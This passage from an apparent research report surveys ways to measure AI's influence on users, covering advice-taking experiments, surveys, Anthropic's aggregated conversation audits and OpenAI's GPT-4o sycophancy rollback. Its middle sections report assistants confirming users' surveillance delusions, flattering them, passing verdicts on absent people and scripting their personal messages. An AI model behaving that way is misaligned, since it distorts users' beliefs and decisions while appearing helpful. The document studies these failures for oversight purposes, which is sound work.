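The most widely discussed physiological evidence comes from a 2025 experiment at the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain areas involved in memory, attention and planning, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them poorly. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without help, and Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

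*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) criticises the experiment's small sample, large number of comparisons and analysis of the brain recordings. It also points out inconsistencies, including a result that the experiment's report gives in opposite directions in two places. Even without these flaws, neither the recordings nor the memory tests would show whether the people who used ChatGPT would be worse at spotting a bad argument in an AI's essay. Their weaker brain activity might mean only that ChatGPT did some of the writing and left them less to do.

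### What a quick approval means

All of these methods infer a state of mind from something an observer can record. They give stronger evidence that someone didn't check than that someone did, as long as the person didn't check another way, such as by telephone or in a paper file. If an accounts clerk approves a changed bank account number without opening anything that shows the old one, the clerk can't have compared the two on screen. But opening a file wouldn't prove that the clerk had read it.

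Even then, an unchecked approval isn't necessarily careless. Like a low detection rate, it can be sensible when errors are rare and do little harm. Suppose the assistant wrongly recommends one payment in 1,000, and a wrong payment of £500 can't be recovered. Approving without a check loses 50p on average. If a check takes a clerk five minutes at £18 an hour, it costs £1.50, so it makes sense to skip it. For a payment of £50,000, the expected loss is £50 and the clerk should check. An unchecked approval would look the same in the log in both cases, and the clerk needs a rough idea of the AI's error rate to choose well.

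The programming study suggests that it is more useful to record whether people obtained the evidence that would expose a likely mistake than to record their effort. The auditor can identify this evidence for each kind of decision. In the billing task it was a test with a refund, and in the accounts department it is a comparison of the old and new account numbers. This method works best when the auditor has planted the mistake and knows which check would reveal it. It doesn't help with mistakes that nobody has anticipated.

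### Watching the people who do the watching

These methods collect far more data about workers than about the AI. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded video from each participant's point of view, along with their screen, keystrokes, gaze and heart data. Their participants had volunteered for a laboratory session. In an office, the glasses that record the video would also film colleagues and customers' documents, and a watch that records heart data could reveal an illness or a pregnancy. Employees who are formally free to refuse may not feel free to when a manager asks.

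Monitoring could also distort the measurements. Clerks who know their employer counts reading time can leave an invoice open while they do something else, and programmers can run tests they know will pass. Employers could also easily start using the data to rank staff rather than to find out whether an AI influences them, even though quick approvals may be the fault of whoever set a target of 60 cases an hour.

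Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voices and heart rates. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this data includes how a person types but not what they write. The Act's preamble gives anger, shame and satisfaction as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It doesn't list trust or attention in either group, so an employer who used skin conductance to estimate how far a clerk trusts the AI would be taking a legal risk. Recording which documents the clerk opened doesn't involve inferring emotions, but data protection law still applies.

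The gaze and bodily signals that raise the most serious legal and ethical problems have been the least useful for telling whether people catch mistakes, so an organisation loses little by leaving them out. In a separate exercise, it could record only what volunteers do inside the application and report the results by team. If eight out of ten doctors approved a draft with a wrong dose without opening the patient's record, the clinic would know what to change without identifying them.

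## What people say about AI's effect on them

The easiest way to look for AI's influence on people is to ask them about it. A clinic could email ten questions to its doctors and have most of the answers within a week. It wouldn't need an answer key, eye trackers or a second version of the AI. The doctors could also describe years of use, including use at home that the clinic's software never records.

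Researchers usually ask how much people trust the system, how confident they are in their decisions, how much effort they put in, whether the result feels like their own and whether they tell others that they used AI. Some of these questions are easier to answer than others. A doctor knows how confident they feel, but to say whether AI saved them effort, they have to guess how hard they would have worked without it. A doctor who has pasted patients' notes into a forbidden chatbot knows they did it, but has good reason not to say so.

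An old survey method helps when people know the answer but want to hide it. Suppose researchers ask doctors whether they have used a chatbot. Each doctor privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that doctor has used one. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points of that come from heads. The other 15 come from the half who told the truth, so about 30% of doctors have used a chatbot. The method needs a sample more than four times as large as direct questioning does for the same precision, and it doesn't help when people don't know the answer themselves.

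### Explaining a choice after making it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, and are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

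Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that such tests are unfair because each shopper saw only one arrangement and so couldn't learn what they would have chosen in another. This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it doesn't help an auditor, because an employee who has seen only one AI recommendation is in the same position.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people will explain choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. One man who missed a swap said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers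 called this choice blindness.

Something similar could happen if an AI tidying up a doctor's notes changed a conclusion and the doctor later defended it. But people probably remember a diagnosis better than which of two strangers' faces they preferred. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly remembered what they had chosen, but few mentioned the agent when they explained why. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Begum Celiktutan, Anne-Kathrin Klesse and Mirjam Tuk also found that people are often unaware of how much generative AI influences their work.

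### Investment advice from people and from AI

People's stated preference for human or AI advice may not predict which influences them more. Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, tested this in three experiments published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. More than 1,250 people took part and could win or lose real money, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Ненавидите нейросети?*. Participants said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, then studied an investment and made a provisional decision. They then received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser and could change the amount. Most preferred a human, but the AI's advice changed their decisions about as much as a human's did.

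Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, give more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people, which appear to be the first two of the three. They measured influence by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) ÷ (advised amount − first amount)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.43, so a typical participant who planned to invest £100 and was advised to invest £200 would have invested £143. The weight did not differ between AI and human advisers.

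The preference for humans was mild, however. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average in the first experiment was 57, and people who are nearly indifferent between two advisers can be expected to treat them nearly alike. Participants with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they preferred, an exception the 2024 abstract of this work repeats. Antipov's statement that even opponents of AI follow its advice about as much as a human's may therefore not hold for the firmest opponents. But he also reports that in one of the three experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, yet were no less responsive to the AI's advice.

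Musso and Kappes suggest that people can dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with a particular piece of advice. Someone who worries about what AI will do to jobs may still find an AI's argument for a cautious investment convincing. The experiments did not test whether the advice was good, so they can't show whether following it was a mistake.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found a wider gap between preference and behaviour in three paid experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. In Greubel and colleagues' index fund experiment, too, human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund moved people's choices less than the chatbot did.

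Other evidence points the opposite way. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found that people favour human advice when they have to act on it, but consider AI advice equally valid when they only have to evaluate it, and that they are more open to AI advice when little is at stake. The stakes in an investment game are probably low even when the money is real, which may explain part of the disagreement. Someone choosing a cancer treatment may therefore be less open to an AI's advice than the investors were.

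### Trust scales and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate a set of statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and combining the scores. The widely used Trust in Automation questionnaire covers six aspects, including how reliable and predictable the system seems, what its developers intend and how readily the person trusts automation in general. Researchers measure reliance from people's decisions, using measures such as the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as something that varies from case to case. A doctor who follows an AI on drug doses but ignores it on diagnoses could have a middling trust score that doesn't show this difference.

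Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people trusted ChatGPT much more than human advisers, but found no detectable difference in behaviour. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. They rated ChatGPT 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of ChatGPT was higher than about 82% of the ratings of humans. People who had talked to ChatGPT planned to donate £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant.

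These results don't show that trust is unimportant. When advisers named an amount, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so following the more trusted adviser would have made little difference to what participants gave. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The published test results imply that ChatGPT's effect on donations, compared with no advice, was between a decrease of about £10 and an increase of about £1.

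The same experiment suggests that asking users whether an assistant manipulates them can give misleading answers. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The more an adviser, human or AI, seemed to agree with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was (a correlation of about −0.4). An assistant could therefore score well by flattering people. Users may also not know whether they are dealing with an AI. Maier and colleagues told all participants truthfully whether their adviser was a human or an AI, yet only 64% of those advised by a human believed they had a human adviser.

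Trust ratings collected during a task can predict how much people rely on AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave each participant 30 problems to work through with a simulated AI. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help with the task. Doctors who took part in a diagnosis task accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

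These ratings were about one assistant and came just before the next decision. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies in which a person's general tendency to trust did not predict reliance, which fits what Musso and Kappes found about trust in AI. Even a well-timed rating is a poor test of an individual, because doctors with high trust still rejected about three quarters of the wrong diagnoses. But such ratings could help decide when to intervene. Inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38% when the AI gave reasons against its own advice while trust was high and reasons for it while trust was low.

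General attitudes towards AI do sometimes matter. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people tried to tell photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. Those with more positive attitudes towards AI did worse, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human, so they are unlikely to be simply worse at the task. The result is compatible with the investment experiments, which measured how much advice influenced people, because someone who likes AI may follow its advice no more often than a sceptic but be worse at choosing when to follow it.

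For a clinic, "How far did you trust this assistant on the last case?" is therefore a better question than "Do you trust AI?".

### A survey of 319 knowledge workers

Surveys about effort are harder to check against behaviour. The best-known is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of tasks they had done with generative AI, and collected 936. For each task, the workers said whether they had thought critically, how much effort this took compared with working without AI, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more.

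This correlation may arise because confidence in AI makes people stop thinking, but the nature of the tasks could also produce it. A worker who asks an AI to put a list in alphabetical order has good reason both to be confident in it and not to think much. Causation could also run the other way, because people who never check an AI's work don't see its mistakes and so stay confident.

Another problem is that both answers came from the same person at the same time. Someone who remembers trusting the AI may infer that they can't have thought very hard, which is the kind of plausible explanation that Nisbett and Wilson described. Suppose this inference accounts for a quarter of the variation in each answer, raising reported confidence and lowering reported thinking, and the rest of the variation in the two answers is unrelated. The correlation would be −0.25 even if confidence had no effect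 on thinking, and a larger survey would not correct this.

A habit of giving high ratings to everything would make the two answers rise together, so it would not explain this result. It might help explain why people who reported more confidence in themselves also reported more critical thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some workers confused spending less effort on using the AI with thinking less critically.

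The correlation is a good reason to run an experiment but not a substitute for one. The workers' descriptions of their tasks may be more useful to an auditor. Many said their effort had moved from producing material to verifying the AI's answers and fitting them into their work. Some said they skipped checking because they were short of time or didn't know enough about the subject to improve the answer. An organisation can test these accounts by planting errors in the tasks where staff say they don't check.

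### Regret, dependence and change over time

Some effects of AI can be found only by asking people about them. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center poll in which American adults had an overwhelmingly negative view of AI while using it more than ever. A company that looked only at its usage figures could mistake the increase for growing approval. In a survey at King's College London, reported by Roar News, 70% of respondents thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI. One wrote, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing".

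That person's chat history would look much like that of someone who loves the tool, and neither would show whether the user feels able to stop. People may cope better without AI than they fear, or worse than they expect. An employer could compare how capable people feel with how they perform during a week without it. But a worker who no longer feels capable of doing their job without AI has a problem even if their performance that week is fine.

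Regret also tends to come after the conversation has been logged. A user who takes an AI's advice to leave a job may be pleased for a month, then regret it for years. But regret about one decision is weak evidence of the AI's effect, because people also regret decisions they made alone, and a bad outcome can change how they remember a sensible choice. If an organisation gives the AI to a random half of its staff and asks everyone the same questions six months later, a difference in regret between the two groups is much stronger evidence. Staff only have to report how they feel, not work out what influenced them, because the random assignment provides the evidence that the AI caused the difference.

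To measure change over time, an employer needs to survey the same people more than once, starting before introducing the AI, because few will later remember accurately how they used to work. Even then, people's standards can change between surveys. A clerk who rates their own checking at 4 out of 5 in both years may be doing half as much in the second because they have forgotten what a thorough check involved. Answers to "When did you last telephone a supplier about a changed account number?" are less affected by this than answers to "How carefully do you check?", and the employer can compare them with the phone records. People who disliked the new system enough to resign will be missing from the second survey, so the employer should question them before they leave.

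## Audits of conversations with deployed assistants

A survey can only record what people noticed and still remember. The company that runs an AI assistant stores what its users typed and what the assistant replied. Reading these conversations would be the obvious way to look for influence, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and most would be appalled to learn that an auditor had read it all.

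### Studying chats that nobody reads

Anthropic uses a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), in which an AI model reads the conversations instead of researchers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the steps. Researchers write a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user is working on or whether the assistant ever pushes back. Claude reads a random sample of conversations and answers the questions. Software tallies the multiple-choice answers and groups similar free-text answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. The software then drops any group with too few conversations or users. The researchers receive the descriptions and counts, but not the conversations.

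Dropping small groups doesn't always hide them. If 70 of the 100 conversations in a group showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the remaining one must have shown high frustration. Anthropic accepts such leaks unless they help identify somebody. It asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from one set of results. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

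Auditors cannot settle a doubtful case by reading the conversation. A badly worded question can put thousands of conversations in the wrong category without making the percentages look any less precise.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used the tool to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, a rating of how far a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did.

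A small model first screened out conversations with malicious users and those where distortion was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
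|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In one pattern of severe reality distortion, users suspected that colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Claude rarely invented things outright. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed or gave a precise answer to something it couldn't know. In value judgement distortion, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude judged people based only on the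 user's account. In action distortion, Claude wrote complete messages for users to send to romantic interests, sometimes adding how many hours to wait before sending them, and users came back for the next one.

Users usually asked for this and rarely pushed back. Conversations about distorted beliefs tended to escalate, while requests for verdicts and scripts mostly stayed at the same level.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and the same share of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which featured in roughly 40% of all conversations. The published counts imply an overall rate of at most 1.9%, so an auditor who read 100 conversations at random would expect to find no more than two, and would find more by sampling mainly from personal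 topics.

Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of each other. This is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale, because a rater who called everything mild would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Small error rates can also distort the count of rare cases. The model found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If it wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be false alarms. Screening errors lower the count instead, since the screening discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the larger model.

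Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The differences between topics are more reliable, because errors that affect every topic alike can't produce gaps that wide, though a model may well misjudge emotional conversations more often than technical ones. Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

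### What one transcript can't show

A high rating doesn't prove harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own health, but whether the patient suffers depends on how the doctor uses that power.

Suppose two people ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, and both send it unchanged. One decided weeks ago and hates writing, while the other was undecided until they saw the draft. The transcripts may be identical, even though the assistant affected only the second person's decision.

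The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018% and no signs of distorted value judgements. Some users sent messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a minimum, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the figures also include people who might have sent an angry message or believed in the conspiracy anyway. Most of the users who acted on false beliefs went on believing them, so an auditor who relied on regret would also miss the people the conversation had influenced most.

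Slow change is even harder to detect, because the tool rates each conversation separately and doesn't connect conversations by the same person. Somebody might ask Claude how to answer their sister's messages in 300 conversations over a year, each rated mild, and end up unable to write to her without help. Ibrahim and colleagues' argument about harms that develop through repeated use applies here, since none of the 300 ratings would reveal the change.

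Counting conversations also doesn't show how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a user who has 500 conversations a year would have a 32% chance of at least one such conversation in a year (1 − (1 − 1/1,300)⁵⁰⁰). The same rate could also come from a small number of users who have such conversations repeatedly, while most users never have one. The random pattern would call for changes to the assistant in general, while the concentrated pattern would call for help aimed at particular users.

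Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues couldn't use them to study trends over a year. They instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. In these, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase.

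But people choose which conversations to rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations have high potential and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model reduces the complaints to 200, the same 30 conversations will make up 4.3% of the total instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility and don't attribute the rise to any one cause.

### Conversations that users liked

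Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion and consistently across topics. The share fell below average when the transcript showed signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations above average.

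These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less obliging reply. Some users may have had good reason to be pleased, such as a shy person who finally had the right words. The ratings don't prove that people enjoy being misled, but they are a poor way to detect misled users, because an auditor would expect high approval both from users the assistant has helped and from users it has convinced of something false.

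This matters for training as well as auditing, because developers often train a preference model to predict which reply people would favour, then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 invented prompts chosen to elicit disempowering replies. Claude wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the ones that the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training on those scores would therefore probably neither make the problem much worse nor fix it.

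### GPT-4o and the wrong measure of success

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a more public example of how approval can mislead. OpenAI described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). It finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

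Before its launch, the update had done well in automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the new version and is compared with everyone else, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

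OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it more sycophantic.

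The A/B test's basic design was sound, but the test failed because approval was treated as evidence that the update was good for users. Random assignment helps an auditor find out what caused an outcome, but the auditor still has to choose an outcome worth measuring.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but a company will still find it hard to act on a report that a model feels slightly off. It could get more useful reports by asking testers a specific question, such as whether a sensible friend would have agreed with the user at that point, and by asking it about long conversations as well as single replies.

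### Letting outsiders ask the questions

The public knows about the GPT-4o tests and the disempowerment ratings because OpenAI and Anthropic decided to publish them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that gave outsiders more control. Three groups designed their own studies for Insights: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each received aggregated results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026.

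The groups chose what to ask, and Anthropic helped them phrase the questions so that the tool could handle them. Its legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, information that could help people break its rules, and accuracy. The agreements left the groups free to publish findings that Anthropic might not like. Anthropic requested some corrections to their descriptions of the method.

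Anthropic's staff also read every group description before handing over the results. They removed or edited those that explained how users had got around the company's safeguards. These changes affected between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. The staff withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading groups. Anthropic's team had the final say on what to share.

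The redactions were too small to change the main findings much, but the choice of customers matters more. Anthropic left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and companies that build their own products on Claude, so the pilot offers no direct evidence about an accounts clerk whose employer supplies the assistant. METR's data came from users of Claude Code, the coding agent from the analysts' trial, but only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic also chose groups it already knew and trusted, which is reasonable in a pilot but wouldn't be in permanent oversight.

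### What the three groups found

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports Stanford's finding that people brought more important work to Claude than earlier research had suggested. In 56% of the conversations that involved a task, the work affected outsiders, was hard to undo or had serious consequences for an organisation. Anthropic describes this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations involved no task, so the share of all conversations is about 37%.

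Users directed the work in 72% of conversations, and they reworked Claude's text far more often than they used it unchanged. Unchanged use fell from 21% for the least important tasks to 13% for the most important. Shao and colleagues conclude that people generally engage actively with AI rather than passively defer to it.

The most important work fits this conclusion less well. Between the second-highest and highest levels of importance, the share of conversations in which people mainly reworked the output fell from 60% to 52%, and criticism also declined. The share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Shao and colleagues describe this rise in their results as closer scrutiny before people rely on the output, but in their conclusion they warn that it might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Their data can't show which interpretation is right, since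 a person who asks Claude to explain a clause before signing a contract may be testing the advice or just getting comfortable with it.

The labels behind these percentages also had little testing. For each question, the Stanford researchers labelled 10 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared their labels with a model's. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the questions until it reached 100%. Ten correct labels out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%, and it could be lower still because the researchers had adjusted the questions to fit those conversations. WildChat also contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

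Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic described the pilot. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm, and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Claude's warmth may improve users' mood, but Claude may also reply more warmly to users who are already cheerful.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which covered seven members of its own staff, found that newer models seemed to save programmers more time. It relied on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. Such estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers, but they would correlate just as well if Claude overestimated the length of every task by half, and METR would then overstate the time saved. The researcher could read 100 randomly chosen messages to check how the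 software had classified them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic could do the same with the pilot's data.

None of the three groups tried to measure whether Claude had changed what people believed or decided. The Stanford group came closest by examining what people did with Claude's output, but a person can reword every sentence of a recommendation and still follow it.

### Questions that create problems

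Anthropic warned the three groups that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will find one, however minor. The warning applies to anyone who uses an AI model to audit conversations. In Anthropic's invented example, the question is about users' attitudes to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still and therefore dislikes running.

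Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations contain a real problem. An auditor who asks a model what the assistant did wrong in each one will get 1,000 answers. If the auditor adds a "nothing notable" option, and the model catches all 20 real problems but wrongly flags 3% of the other conversations, the number of reported problems falls to about 49, which is still more than twice the true number.

The descriptions of groups have a similar bias, because the tool's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly. Conversations in which an assistant simply agreed with users may end up in a group labelled "uncritical sycophancy". The label also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the group rather than the typical one. Anthropic previously found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly match their group's description, but it measured this only for topics. It advises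 against citing that figure for judgements about how Claude behaved or how users felt.

The disempowerment rates are less vulnerable to this problem because the scale included "none" and the first model had already screened out irrelevant conversations. But the accounts of persecution stories and scripted love messages came from group descriptions, which Sharma and colleagues noticed sometimes departed from the underlying transcripts. These accounts are good evidence that such conversations take place, but weak evidence of how often each pattern occurs.

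### Chat logs, surveys and a four-week trial

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined conversation analysis with evidence from users. They used automated analysis to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and ran a 28-day randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people.

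A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. This makes it more likely that severe disempowerment potential is also concentrated in a few people, though emotional use and distorted beliefs differ. The concentration is also a reason to distrust averages, because a change that harms one user in 200 would barely move them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that the trial's 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The effects of voice were mixed and depended partly on how people felt at the start and how long they used it.

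People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Participants chose how much to use it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how the same month would have gone without one. But it tracked how people's feelings changed over four weeks, which isn't possible when analysing separate, anonymous conversations.

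In randomised trials with 3,532 people, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over a month, users came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached to them. A company that only asked users each week how much they enjoyed the chatbot would have seen enjoyment fall and missed the growing attachment.

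High ratings can therefore accompany distorted beliefs, and ratings can fall while attachment grows. Ratings can still help show whether an answer was clear or a program worked, but they are a bad substitute for asking people later what they believe, what they did and whether they still agree with it.

### What independent access would need

Outside researchers would need to follow the same people, with their consent. They could recruit a panel of users for six months, ask about their beliefs, plans and dependence on the assistant at the start and at intervals, and link the answers to their conversations. Two thousand people who each had ten conversations a week would produce 520,000 conversations over the six months. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 400 of these would have severe reality distortion potential. The researchers could see whether those 400 conversations came from 400 people or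 20.

Companies can already link some of this information. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) links survey answers to data on how the respondents use Claude. Under a privacy notice for its interviews, Anthropic may combine participants' answers with summaries of their usage, and may analyse one person's responses to several studies together. The external pilot offered no such links, because each group's data came from a separate random sample of conversations and didn't follow anyone over time.

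Panel members could also let a few researchers read their conversations under strict rules, much as patients let researchers use their medical records. By reading 400 conversations that the model had rated severe, researchers could estimate the share of false alarms to within about 5 percentage points. Evaluators who work inside AI laboratories could read the conversations without moving them off the company's computers.

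To measure influence, the researchers would also need a comparison. The provider could give half the panel a version of the assistant that asks what the user wants to say before drafting a personal message, and the other half a version that drafts it immediately. A month later, the researchers could ask both halves whether they still stood by the messages they had sent. A company might reasonably release either version, so this experiment would be easier to justify than one in which the assistant secretly argues for something.

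Workplace use needs a separate arrangement, because both the employer and the staff would have to agree, and staff must be able to refuse without their manager finding out. Someone other than the provider should draw the sample and settle disputes over redactions. Researchers should also put the same questions to several companies. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other providers could rate their own conversations the same way. The researchers expect rates to differ considerably between assistants.

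All this would cost more than the pilot, which Anthropic already found slow and resource-intensive. A panel would also miss some of the people who most need help. Someone who believes a government agency is watching them through their phone is unlikely to volunteer for a study that records their conversations. For such users, anonymous analysis of ordinary traffic may still provide the best evidence, even though it can't show what happened to them afterwards.

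## Audits of recommendation feeds from outside the platform

Researchers need the provider's cooperation or the users' consent to study an assistant's conversations. Social media feeds are more open to outsiders, because anyone can create an account and users can let researchers see or even rearrange what appears on their screens.

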